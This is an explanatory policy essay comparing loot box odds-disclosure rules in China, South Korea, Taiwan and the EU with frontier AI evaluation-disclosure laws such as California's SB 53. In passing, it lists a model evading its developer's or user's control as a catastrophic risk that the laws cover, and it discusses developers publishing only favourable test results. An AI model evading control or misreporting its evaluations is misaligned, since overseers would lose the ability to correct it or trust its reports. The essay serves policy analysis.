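# Loot box odds disclosure as a precedent for publishing the safety evaluation results of frontier AI models

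## What odds disclosure and system cards are, and why compare them

Odds disclosure means publishing the probability of each reward from a loot box. A loot box is a video game item with random contents that players buy with real money, directly or through a game currency. A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to describe it and report its test results. China has required game companies to publish their odds since May 2017, and South Korea later passed its own law. More recently, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most capable AI models to publish or report some of their safety results. The game rules are much older than the AI rules, so there is already a record of who obeyed them and what happened to companies that published false odds.

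### Loot boxes, drop rates and pity systems

A loot box may appear in a game as a treasure chest, a pack of cards, a prize wheel or a capsule-toy machine. According to Xiao's encyclopedia entry *Loot Boxes* (2022), they probably descend from the sealed booster packs of trading card games such as Magic: The Gathering, which players keep buying because the strongest cards are often the rarest. Many games also give out free loot boxes, but policymakers have focused almost entirely on paid ones.

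A drop rate is the probability that one draw from a loot box gives a stated reward. Small drop rates are easy to misread. At a drop rate of 1%, each draw fails with probability 0.99, so a hundred independent draws all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. This means that more than a third of players who pay for a hundred draws don't get the reward, though they might have supposed that a hundred draws would nearly guarantee it. A player needs 230 draws for a 90% chance of getting it.

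Some games soften this with a pity system, a rule that raises the drop rate or guarantees a reward after a set number of failures. *Gaming the system* (Xiao, Henderson and colleagues, 2021) describes one in the mobile game Arknights, where a player who opens nine boxes without a higher-rarity item is certain to get one from the tenth. Other games give the guarantee only to players who buy ten boxes at once.

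A pity system guarantees a reward after a set number of failed draws, so its odds can be stated in more than one way. If a reward has a 1% drop rate and is guaranteed on the 100th draw after 99 failures, a player needs about 63 draws on average to get it, instead of 100 without the guarantee. Over many draws, the reward turns up about 1.6% of the time, so a company could accurately publish either 1% or 1.6%. Pity systems also make it correct to believe that a win is due after a string of losses, which is a fallacy in roulette. Xiao and colleagues worried that players might carry this belief into casinos, though they knew of no research on whether this happens.

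Governments began to pay attention to loot boxes because they feared that players, especially children, would overspend or develop gambling problems. A survey that Xiao and colleagues cite found loot boxes in 59 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in the UK, and nearly 95% of those games were rated suitable from age 12. In Britain, 22.9% of 11- to 16-year-olds said they had paid for a loot box. Spending is also very uneven. In one popular game in mainland China, the top 1% of spenders accounted for 26.3% of loot box revenue. More than a dozen studies have found that people with worse gambling problems spend more on loot boxes. Xiao notes that this is a correlation, and that nobody yet knew whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them.

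Harm from loot boxes was plausible but causation was unproven, so most governments considered a ban excessive but didn't want to do nothing. Belgium's gambling regulator did in effect ban paid loot boxes. According to a Royal Society summary of later research, the British government asked the industry, through its trade body Ukie, to write its own rules instead of facing a law. Odds disclosure is a middle option because it gives buyers some information without restricting sales. The legal scholar Moshirnia (2019) explicitly proposed it as a way to avoid an outright ban. Early doubters included Anna Laitin of Consumer Reports, who said at a US Federal Trade Commission hearing that "a kid is not going to make a better decision with odds disclosure," as reported in GamesIndustry.biz's *Consumer advocates to ESRB, FTC*.

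### Frontier models, evaluations and system cards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. California's SB 53 defines the term more precisely, as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

An evaluation tests what such a model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. A fairly typical example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions about virology that include images. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety made the test and gave it to human experts, who scored 0.221 on average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports a score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic treats any score at or above the expert average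 as notable. Deciding what the score implies about danger takes judgement, because answering questions about viruses is very different from making one. Anthropic considered the score alongside other tests and the opinions of expert testers, and concluded only that the model may be able to give significant help to someone with basic training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon.

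The score is also less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Anthropic had recently updated its version of the test to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, so their ranking reversed although neither model had changed. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, which seems right, but this means that such scores are only estimates. Much of the uncertainty comes from elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, extra training and number of attempts that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Models with safeguards tend to refuse questions about pathogens, so they score badly for reasons unrelated to what they know. Anthropic therefore took several of its biology scores from an earlier version of the model without the safeguards.

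System cards began as a voluntary practice outside frontier AI. They grew out of model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019 to set out a model's intended use, limitations and performance across different groups of people (*Knowledge Cards*, 2026). In February 2022, Meta published what it called its inaugural system card, for the software that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta wanted a document that ordinary users could follow. It argued in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) that a product usually combines several models, so a card for each model leaves out how they work together. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues had made the technical case in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (2022), the day before Meta published its card.

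OpenAI took up the name, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration. OpenAI also released a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, while it was becoming more secretive in other respects. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. System cards have since grown to a length few ordinary users will read. Anthropic's card of September 2026 runs to more than 200 pages and covers catastrophic risks, cyberattack skills, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's own welfare, and general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

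While disclosure was voluntary, each developer decided how much to say and could say less the next time. NTIA, a US government agency, reports in *AI System Disclosures* that Meta's card for its LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, while the card for its successor, LLaMA 2, mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. California's legislature cited such uneven reporting as a reason for SB 53, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into enforceable public accountability. Large developers must now publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and may do so in a system card. A card can therefore contain both the catastrophic-risk results that California requires and material the developer chose to include, such as coding scores and a chapter on model welfare.

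### Three jobs a disclosure can do

Publishing a figure can inform buyers, let outsiders check a company, and expose the company to punishment if the figure is false. Considering these effects separately is useful because a disclosure rule may fail at one and still be worth having for another.

People usually think of loot box odds disclosure as a way to inform the buyer. A player who learns that a reward has a drop rate of 0.1% may decide to keep the money. This works only if the player finds the figure, understands it and cares, and Laitin objects that children will not. System cards are even less useful for this purpose. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic when a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage. That harm would fall mostly on people other than the user, so someone choosing between two chatbots has little personal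 reason to compare their virology scores.

Checking a company depends on a few expert readers rather than the ordinary buyer. Xiao and colleagues relate that the card game Hearthstone once ran an undisclosed pity system, which players discovered by analysing large samples of their own purchases. A published drop rate gives such players a number to compare with their data. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report that GovAI researchers helped to write, interprets SB 53 similarly, as a law under which companies disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and government bodies get the power to verify their claims. For these expert readers, a 200-page system card may be more useful than a short one.

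The remaining purpose of disclosure is legal, and a disclosure can serve it even if no customer reads it. A company that publishes no odds has made no false statement about them. If it publishes odds of 1% and the figure is false, a regulator can act on that without first settling whether loot boxes cause gambling problems. SB 53 likewise forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

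### Whether the precedent transfers

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of loot box odds disclosure and AI disclosure before. The closest existing comparison is with food labels. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that make developers describe their training data, which advocates call nutrition facts for AI. It finds gaps between a law's aims and what it makes companies disclose, between the legal duty and its enforcement, and between the information and any change in what companies do. Food labels are themselves a poor model. When the US Food and Drug Administration took random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the responsible agencies later stopped random sampling.

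Loot box odds are close to an ideal case for disclosure, because a drop rate is a single number that the company chooses and a patient outsider can check by opening boxes. Where disclosure has failed even under those conditions, there is no obvious reason to expect it to work better for AI developers' results, and successes that depended on the number being exact may not carry over. AI disclosures would be easier to monitor, though, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with many thousands of games, and a small office could read every system card.

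Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) examines whether regulation centred on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risk. Evidence from loot box odds disclosure cannot answer that question directly, and how much it can contribute depends on five narrower questions.

1. Does the law fix what must be published? The pity system above allowed two truthful answers, 1% and 1.6%, and a company free to choose will probably prefer whichever sells more. An evaluation leaves far more open: which test, which version of the test, which version of the model, with or without safeguards. If the law says only "results", two developers can both comply and still publish figures that nobody can compare.

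2. Is the figure something the company sets, or an estimate? A drop rate is a setting in the game's software. If the software follows it, the published number is simply true. No file at Anthropic contains the true virology ability of Mythos 5.1. There are only scores, which move with the test and the elicitation, so a wrong score may be a lie, a mistake or an honest result from a weaker method.

3. Can an outsider test it? Anyone with money or enough fellow players can collect draws. Repeating an evaluation takes the questions and the scoring method, and for dangerous subjects it may also take a version of the model without safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Some claims are out of reach even with full use of the finished product. Shen and colleagues point out that no amount of querying a model will reveal whether people consented to the use of their data.

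4. Does anyone act on it? For loot boxes this mostly means players spending less, or companies designing fairer boxes because they know the odds will show. For AI the likelier readers are regulators, researchers, journalists, business customers and rival developers. A figure that changes nobody's decision can still support a prosecution, but then somebody has to bring one.

5. Does a false figure cost more than it earns? The expected cost is roughly the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, plus whatever the company loses in refunds and reputation. If regulators catch one false figure in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain before it deters on its own. Laws do not always come near that. California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, names no agency to enforce it, and Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to run through a general statute on unfair competition,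 with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Unless a court counted a great many violations, a large developer would hardly notice.

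## What the odds laws make game companies publish

Every odds-disclosure rule makes game companies publish drop rates, but the rules differ in how much they leave the company to decide. China's rule, in force since 2017, leaves almost everything about presentation to the company, while South Korea's, in force since 22 March 2024, specifies details down to the decimal place. An app store rule, a law in Taiwan and a set of British industry principles came between the two, and the European Commission proposed odds disclosure for the whole EU in November 2026. Much of the detail in the Korean rule exists because a company can publish a true figure that still misleads.

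### From China to the British principles

Odds disclosure began as a voluntary practice. Game companies in Japan proposed it as an industry rule in 2012, and China was the first country to require it by law. China's Ministry of Culture issued a notice of the requirement in December 2016, five months before it took effect.

The notice requires little beyond the odds themselves. According to the researcher Leon Xiao and colleagues, a company may put them either on the purchase page inside the game or on its official website. The company also chooses the size and wording of any link or symbol that leads players to the odds, their position on the website, and how to express the probabilities. This matters more in a large game, such as one in their sample with 433 types of loot box, where a player could know that the odds were on the website and still struggle to find the right ones. Nearly all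 companies published odds, but Xiao wrote in *How should the UK video game industry self-regulate loot boxes?* that the vast majority of the Chinese disclosures were not prominent or easy to reach. Xiao thinks the likely reason is that companies had this much choice.

Chinese law also covers pity systems, though only by implication. Xiao and colleagues reason that a pity system changes the odds, so a company that does not disclose the system has not disclosed the odds. That seems right, but it leaves unclear how a company should describe changing odds.

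Apple followed in December 2017 with a rule requiring iOS games worldwide to disclose loot box odds, including in many countries that had no law on the subject. Because this is self-regulation, it depends on Apple's willingness to act against games that earn it money, and Xiao and colleagues saw no sign of active enforcement.

On 1 January 2023, Taiwan became the second jurisdiction to require companies by law to disclose loot box odds. The government added this duty to the terms that online game contracts must contain, as Xiao and Liu (2024) describe in *Compliance with video game loot box probability disclosure regulations in Taiwan*. Companies must give the odds of the different items as percentages, so calling an item "rare" is not enough. They must also state, in set words or similar ones, that the product depends on chance and that buying it does not guarantee any particular item. No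 other jurisdiction had asked for such a message. Taiwan gave no specific instructions or official translation, which left Xiao and Liu unsure how well companies would comply.

The Dutch consumer regulator reached a similar result by interpreting existing EU consumer protection law as requiring odds for each individual item a player could get. It also wants prices in euros instead of a virtual currency. *Compliance with loot box regulation in the UK, the Netherlands, China* (Xiao, 2024) describes the Dutch regulator as the only one to demand euro prices for all in-game purchases.

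In Britain, Ukie published the industry's own principles on 18 July 2023. They include odds disclosure, labels warning that a game contains loot boxes, and a commitment to stop under-18s from buying loot boxes without a parent's consent, which companies may meet by different technical means. Before the principles appeared, Xiao had advised the industry to set minimum standards that left companies no discretion, to avoid repeating China's mistake. Xiao also suggested that the industry declare its rules a "code of conduct" under Britain's consumer protection regulations of 2008. Prosecutors could then bring criminal charges against a company that had voluntarily signed up and broken a verifiable promise.

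### What South Korea requires

South Korea's disclosure duty is in article 33(2) of the Game Industry Promotion Act. It took effect in March 2024, a month after the culture ministry published its guideline on disclosure. The law firm Shin & Kim dates the duty to August 2025, but that is when separate rules on damages began (Law Firm LIN, 2026).

The law covers three types of item. A capsule item is the familiar loot box, which the player buys or uses to get another item chosen by chance. An upgradable item changes the type, grade or performance of something the player already has, such as a paid scroll that may or may not strengthen a sword. A combinable item comes from merging a purchased item with other items, and chance decides the result. If the law covered only loot boxes, a company could easily get around it by selling the sword at a fixed price and then charging for random attempts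 to improve it.

For each type of item, the company must publish the probability of every possible outcome. If a sword upgrade can succeed, fail or destroy the sword, the company must publish three probabilities. If an item belongs to more than one type, the company must publish everything required for each.

Some items carry further duties:

- If the company limits the number of items or the period of sale, it must state the total quantity or the dates.
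- If buying, using or combining items changes the drop rate, it must describe the change.
- If the item has a pity system, it must state the exact condition that triggers the guarantee, such as the number of purchases, openings, upgrades or combinations.

The rule on limited quantities matters because a drop rate alone may not give buyers enough information when stock is limited. If only ten copies of a sword exist and other players have already won them all, the published rate for that sword is no longer useful.

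Companies must normally express probabilities as percentages, though they may use a fraction or a mathematical function where players would understand it better. They may round, but LIN explains that the last digit must be at least four places to the right of the first non-zero digit, which gives at least five significant digits. A chance of 1 in 30,000 therefore becomes 0.0033333%. Yoon & Yang's *GRAC Steps Up Enforcement Against Overseas Game Companies* (2026) gives the requirement more loosely as four decimal places. At four decimal places, a very rare reward with a chance of one in three million would appear as 0.0000%, and players could not distinguish it from one that never drops. LIN's version is the safer guide because it still works for such small numbers.

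South Korea also regulates where companies publish the odds. They must appear in the game, directly on the screens where a player buys, looks up or uses the item. The company must also post them on its website in a form that people can search by text or number, which presumably excludes a picture of a table. A searchable page helps players and anyone who wants to collect the odds of many items and compare them over time. Advertisements need only tell viewers that the game contains such items. China, by contrast, lets a company choose between publishing the odds in the game and on its website.

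Before changing anything it has to disclose, a company must announce the details and the date in the game and on the website. Without this rule, a company could lower a drop rate and update the published figure on the same day. The figure would always be accurate, but players who had been saving up for the item would find out too late or not at all.

The exemptions are fairly narrow. The duty doesn't cover items that players can only earn through play, or items from free events and coupons. It also doesn't cover items bought with a basic game currency, unless players can buy that currency, even indirectly. The law applies to online games on phones and computers, but not to games supplied to arcades or games that don't need an age rating. Very small companies, with average annual revenue of at most 100 million won (roughly US$65,000) over three years, are also exempt. Every company that makes,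 distributes or provides the game has to be that small, so a tiny studio with a large publisher still has to disclose. Foreign companies have the same duty as Korean ones.

### How the regulator closed gaps

Even a rule this detailed left room for argument. In December 2025, South Korea's Game Rating and Administration Committee (GRAC), which monitors odds disclosure, published a collection of violation cases. The cases in Shin & Kim's summary seem to show companies following the rule in form while withholding the figure that a player needs.

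A company can publish odds by grade instead of by item. Suppose a box has a 1% chance of a legendary item, and there are 20 legendary items. A player who opens a hundred boxes has a 63% chance of getting at least one legendary item. But most players want a particular item, and if all 20 are equally likely, its drop rate is 0.05% and the chance of getting it in a hundred boxes is under 5%. The company could also make the most popular item a hundred times rarer than the others and still truthfully publish 1% for the grade. GRAC requires a separate probability for each item, even when items share a grade or category. Yoon & Yang list grade-only disclosure among the typical violations that GRAC was still finding in 2026.

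GRAC also requires companies to publish odds for each item in a bundle. The requirement covers dice rolls and roulette wheels, whatever the company calls them. Free items are exempt, but only if the player doesn't have to pay at any stage of getting them. Otherwise, a company could give away a locked chest and sell the key without disclosing the odds.

GRAC also found companies that changed the odds under certain conditions without properly disclosing either the starting rate or what triggered the change. The case studies require both. For a pity system, the company must give separate probabilities for players who have met the condition and players who have not. If the drop rate rises before the guarantee, the company must also explain the size of the increase and how it works. The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), which penalises false odds as consumer deception, has dealt with the reverse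 case, in which a company sold loot boxes for about five years without disclosing that players had no chance of getting one item until they had used the boxes a certain number of times.

At a briefing on 10 July 2026, GRAC explained how companies should disclose a drop rate that changes. If the rate follows a fixed rule, such as rising with each attempt after ten failures in a row, the company should publish the rule. If the rate depends on the individual player, the company should show that player the current probability. Companies whose systems are too complicated for either method may ask GRAC what to do.

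The instruction on individual players addresses a concern of Xiao and colleagues, who cite a review of industry patents which found that a game could identify a player likely to spend heavily on a rare item and then lower that player's odds of getting it. Nobody knew whether any game did this. Under GRAC's guidance, such a player would at least see the lower figure before paying. But the figure would be true only for that player at that moment, so other players could not check it in the usual way, by pooling their results.

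### A pity item, disclosed wrongly and then correctly

Suppose a loot box can contain a dragon in one of four colours, all equally likely. On each of the first ten draws, the chance of getting any dragon is 2%. After ten failures in a row, the chance rises by 10 percentage points with each further draw, so a player who has failed 19 times in a row is certain to get a dragon on the 20th draw. Winning a dragon resets the count.

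A company that wanted an attractive figure could publish "Dragon: 8.3%", which is accurate as a long-run average because a player gets a dragon about once in every 12 draws. But most of those dragons come after many failed draws. Someone relying on that figure would expect five boxes to give about a 35% chance of at least one dragon, while the real chance is under 10%. The chance of getting the red dragon is about 2.5%.

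Publishing only "Dragon: 2%" would not exaggerate the chance on the first draw, but it would still break the Korean rule. That disclosure leaves out the trigger, the size of the increase and the guarantee, and gives one figure for four different items.

A correct disclosure would look more like this, with the same figures for each of the other three colours:

| Failures in a row so far | Any dragon on the next draw | Red dragon on the next draw |
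|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 12% | 3% |
| 11 | 22% | 5.5% |
| Each further failure, up to 18 | 10 points more | 2.5 points more |
| 19 | 100% | 25% |

The company would also have to explain that a win resets the count. The last row is probably the most useful to a buyer. An advertisement could truthfully promise a dragon within 20 draws, but even on the guaranteed draw, a player who wants the red one has only a one-in-four chance of getting it.

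The table still leaves out what the dragon is likely to cost. A player needs about 12 draws on average to get any dragon and about 48 to get the red one, but the Korean list of required information doesn't include the average number of draws or the average price. Players have to work these out themselves, and few are likely to. A disclosure can let an expert work out everything and still omit the number that would help an ordinary buyer most.

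For odds that change, South Korea makes the game company publish the conditions along with the odds. This rule would work less well for AI evaluations. A game company can describe how its odds work completely because it wrote the mechanism. An AI developer can describe how it ran a test, but it can't list every condition under which the model would have scored higher.

### The European proposal

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state without each government writing its own version.

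The proposal would require companies to disclose the odds of paid loot boxes and let every player switch the boxes off, and it would ban their sale to under-18s, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*. Game currencies would be off by default for minors until a parent approved them, but a parent's approval would not unlock loot boxes.

Reports of the odds requirement differ in a way that may matter. Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes, virtual currencies* (2026) describes the leaked draft as requiring companies to disclose the probability of getting each item. Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, describes the published proposal as requiring them to show which types of item can drop and the odds for each type. If "type" could mean a whole grade of items, companies could try to publish a single figure of 1% for 20 legendary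 items of very different rarity, a practice GRAC had to rule out in South Korea.

The proposal would require a price in real money, which the Korean list lacks, for anything that players buy with a game currency. Companies could not make that price look lower by basing it on bulk discounts. If the loot box with the dragons showed a price of €3, a player could multiply that by 48 to find that the red dragon costs about €144 on average. The player would still have to do this calculation, but with only the odds and a price of "300 gems", they would first have to work out what a gem costs.

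How many games the ban would cover depends on what counts as a game for minors. The stricter rules apply if a game is directed at minors, or if the company knows with reasonable certainty that a player is under 18. According to Mobilegamer.biz, the leaked draft treats minors as a significant audience once they make up 25% of the total, and it accepts an age rating as evidence that a game is aimed at them. Industry groups, which call the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate", take this to mean that every game rated below 18 by PEGI, Europe's age-rating system for games, would count as directed at children. Since June 2026, PEGI has given games that sell paid random items a rating of at least 16. Petrov points out that, on the industry's reading, most of these games could fall under the ban because of the rating they received for selling loot boxes. Only games rated 18 could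 then go on selling loot boxes, with published odds, to adults.

The Commission would keep odds disclosure for adults but would not rely on it to protect children, which is close to Laitin's position at the US hearing. The proposal may still change a great deal. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments had taken a position on it when it was published, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Companies would have 12 months to prepare after it became law.

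The text of a law doesn't show whether companies obey it, and stricter rules don't necessarily lead to better compliance. A company that must publish every outcome to five digits, both in the game and on a website, can break the rule in many more ways than one that may put a table wherever it likes. GRAC reported in July 2026 that the violation rate among overseas companies had risen since 2024 under the most detailed of these rules.

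## What AI laws make developers publish about evaluations

The new AI rules in California, New York, Illinois and the EU do not require developers to run any particular evaluation or publish any particular score. South Korea, by contrast, requires game companies to publish the probability of every possible outcome of a loot box. Under California's law, a large AI developer must write its own plan for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a summary of what it found. The three American laws also apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, and most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were below that threshold.

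### What California requires

New York and Illinois took most of the wording of their laws from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

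Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give the developer's web address, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items is a test result, so a start-up with $400 million in revenue could release the most capable model in the world and comply with a report that contains no evaluations.

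Large developers must add summaries of four more things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their frontier AI framework, which is the published plan for assessing and limiting such risks
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- any other steps they took to follow the framework for that model

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The harm must reach a minimum scale, and the model must contribute to it in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The duty therefore doesn't cover tests of whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice, even if the results are alarming.

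A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects the model from theft. The developer must comply with its framework but may change it. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. South Korea is stricter about changes to loot box odds, which a game company must announce before making them.

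The public report covers only models that a developer releases to others. If a company keeps a model for its own staff, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may learn nothing about a company's most capable model until the company releases it.

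### Redactions and false statements

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. None of Korea's exemptions from loot box odds disclosure covers trade secrets.

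These terms are reasonable, but they may not matter much in practice. A developer has to explain any redactions in the document it publishes, but that document is a summary, which leaves things out anyway. If a developer runs twelve biology tests and describes eight, it has probably not redacted the other four in the law's sense, so it does not have to disclose that they exist.

The ban on false statements protects better against this. Under SB 53, it covers what any frontier developer says about its models' catastrophic risks and how it manages them. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. A summary that left out the four worst results could be misleading even if every sentence in it were true.

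The good-faith exception protects a false statement only if it was also reasonable. Suppose a developer reports that its model knows little about making pathogens, and outsiders later get much better answers from the same model. If the developer used the usual elicitation methods and believed the result, the exception would probably protect it. If it had a higher score on file but published the lower one, it did not act in good faith. The case is harder if the developer sincerely believed a low score but had tested a version of the model that refused most of the questions. A court would then have to decide whether the developer acted reasonably.

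A court could not decide that without some idea of what competent testing looks like, and SB 53 does not define it. The court could judge the testing against the developer's own framework, but a vague framework would be little help. False drop rates are easier to judge because the correct figure is in the game's software.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a transparency report with the same contents as California's, and its rules on redaction and false statements are almost word for word the same. The similarity is partly deliberate. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment replaced New York's computing-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test.

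New York's law differs from California's in a few ways that could matter later. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California's requires only a description of the developer's approach. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services administers the law and must agree to any change in the schedule for reports on internal use. The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The statute's examples of these concern incidents and frameworks, not evaluations, but the list is not exhaustive. This is probably the easiest way in the three states to require a set of evaluation results, since the legislature would not have to pass another law.

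The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also follows California, but it requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This resembles the Korean rule that odds on a website must be searchable. A machine-readable format should help people compare many reports, although software can extract a score only if the developer has included one.

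The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The section on transparency reports sets no later date, even though it requires assessments made under the framework. In 2027 a developer can presumably use the framework that California already requires. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws together as a de facto national standard because developers release their models nationwide.

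The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. The European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how providers can meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties are binding.

Under the Code's safety chapter, a provider sends a full model report to the EU's AI Office, normally before putting the model on the market. The report explains how the provider identified and analysed the risks, what it found, and why it considers them acceptable. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The provider publishes a summarised version only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

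The Code also goes further than the American laws by naming four risks that signatories must always consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must use state-of-the-art evaluations and make a serious attempt to elicit the model's capabilities, but they choose which evaluations to run.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU Code |
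|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Presumed over 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can designate others |
| What the public gets | Summaries of assessments and results | Summaries of assessments and results | The same summaries, in machine-readable form | A shorter version of the model report, where necessary |
| What the government gets | Confidential summaries on internal use | Confidential summaries on internal use | Confidential summaries on internal use | The full model report |
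| Who chooses the evaluations | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, within four required risks |

### How a developer chooses its own test

The American laws let developers choose their evaluations through their frameworks. The developer decides which capabilities would be dangerous, sets a threshold for each, picks the tests that will show whether a model has crossed it, and then reports on those tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, describes this procedure as existing practice. SB 53 made the procedure compulsory but left the choice of capabilities, thresholds and tests to the companies.

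The available tests can differ greatly. For biological weapons, a developer could use a multiple-choice test such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which is cheap and quick. It could also run what the Frontier Model Forum calls a threat simulation. Novices attempt a harmless version of the key steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the developer measures how much the model improves their success. A threat simulation comes much closer to measuring whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, but it is slow and expensive. Either test would satisfy SB 53 if the developer's framework provided for it.

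The law requires "results", but its text does not clearly require any numbers. A large developer could publish something like this: "We assessed the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. It did not reach our thresholds. One outside organisation took part." This statement summarises the assessments, their results and the involvement of outsiders, though a court might require more.

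Real reports contain far more than that, though they often state results relative to the developer's own reference points. On its Transparency Hub, a website that condenses its system cards, Anthropic introduces the catastrophic-risk results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 by explaining that the model is not more capable than the company's most advanced models and is less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests. This is useful to someone who already knows how dangerous Opus 5.5 is, but it doesn't help much in comparing Sonnet 5.5 with a model from OpenAI or Google.

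The California Legislature's findings at the start of SB 53 call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the section on transparency reports encourages developers to follow industry best practice without requiring it. Politics explains some of this difference. The governor had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower and very light-touch.

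The probabilities in a complete list of odds add up to 100%. If a company publishes a 30% chance that a sword upgrade succeeds and a 65% chance that it fails, any reader can see that 5% is missing and ask whether the sword sometimes breaks. Evaluation scores have no such total, so a report with eight biology tests looks as complete as one with twelve.

This makes it hard to notice when a developer publishes only favorable results, which can badly mislead readers. Suppose a model is above a danger threshold, and each of ten imperfect tests has a 10% chance of wrongly putting it below. If the developer publishes all ten results, readers will on average see nine warnings and one reassuring result. If the developer may choose which one to publish, and the errors are independent, it has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of having at least one reassuring result to choose. South Korea dealt with a similar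 problem in loot boxes by requiring the odds of every outcome and rejecting a single figure for a whole grade of items. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a duty to list every evaluation that the developer ran on a covered risk.

### Proposals for a fixed minimum

A fixed minimum could be a list of tests every developer must run, or a list of facts every developer must report about whatever tests it runs. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is the second kind. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and includes a three-page template for developers to fill in.

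Under the standard, a developer should explain what a test measures and why that matters for a real threat, how it built and graded the test, which version of the model it used, and how it tried to bring out the model's best performance. It should also report the score, a comparison such as the performance of human experts, and how it reached its conclusion from the result. Without these details, a reader of Anthropic's virology scores would not know that the test had changed between models or that the safeguards were off, and could mistake a change from 0.56 to 0.59 for progress.

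STREAM lets developers choose their own tests, so a developer could still pick an easy one. But readers would be able to see that it was easy, because the developer would have to publish how human experts scored on it and explain why it was relevant.

Other proposals would have every developer publish the same measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators verify them. These figures describe the company instead of a particular model, so they are useful for models that nobody outside the company has seen.

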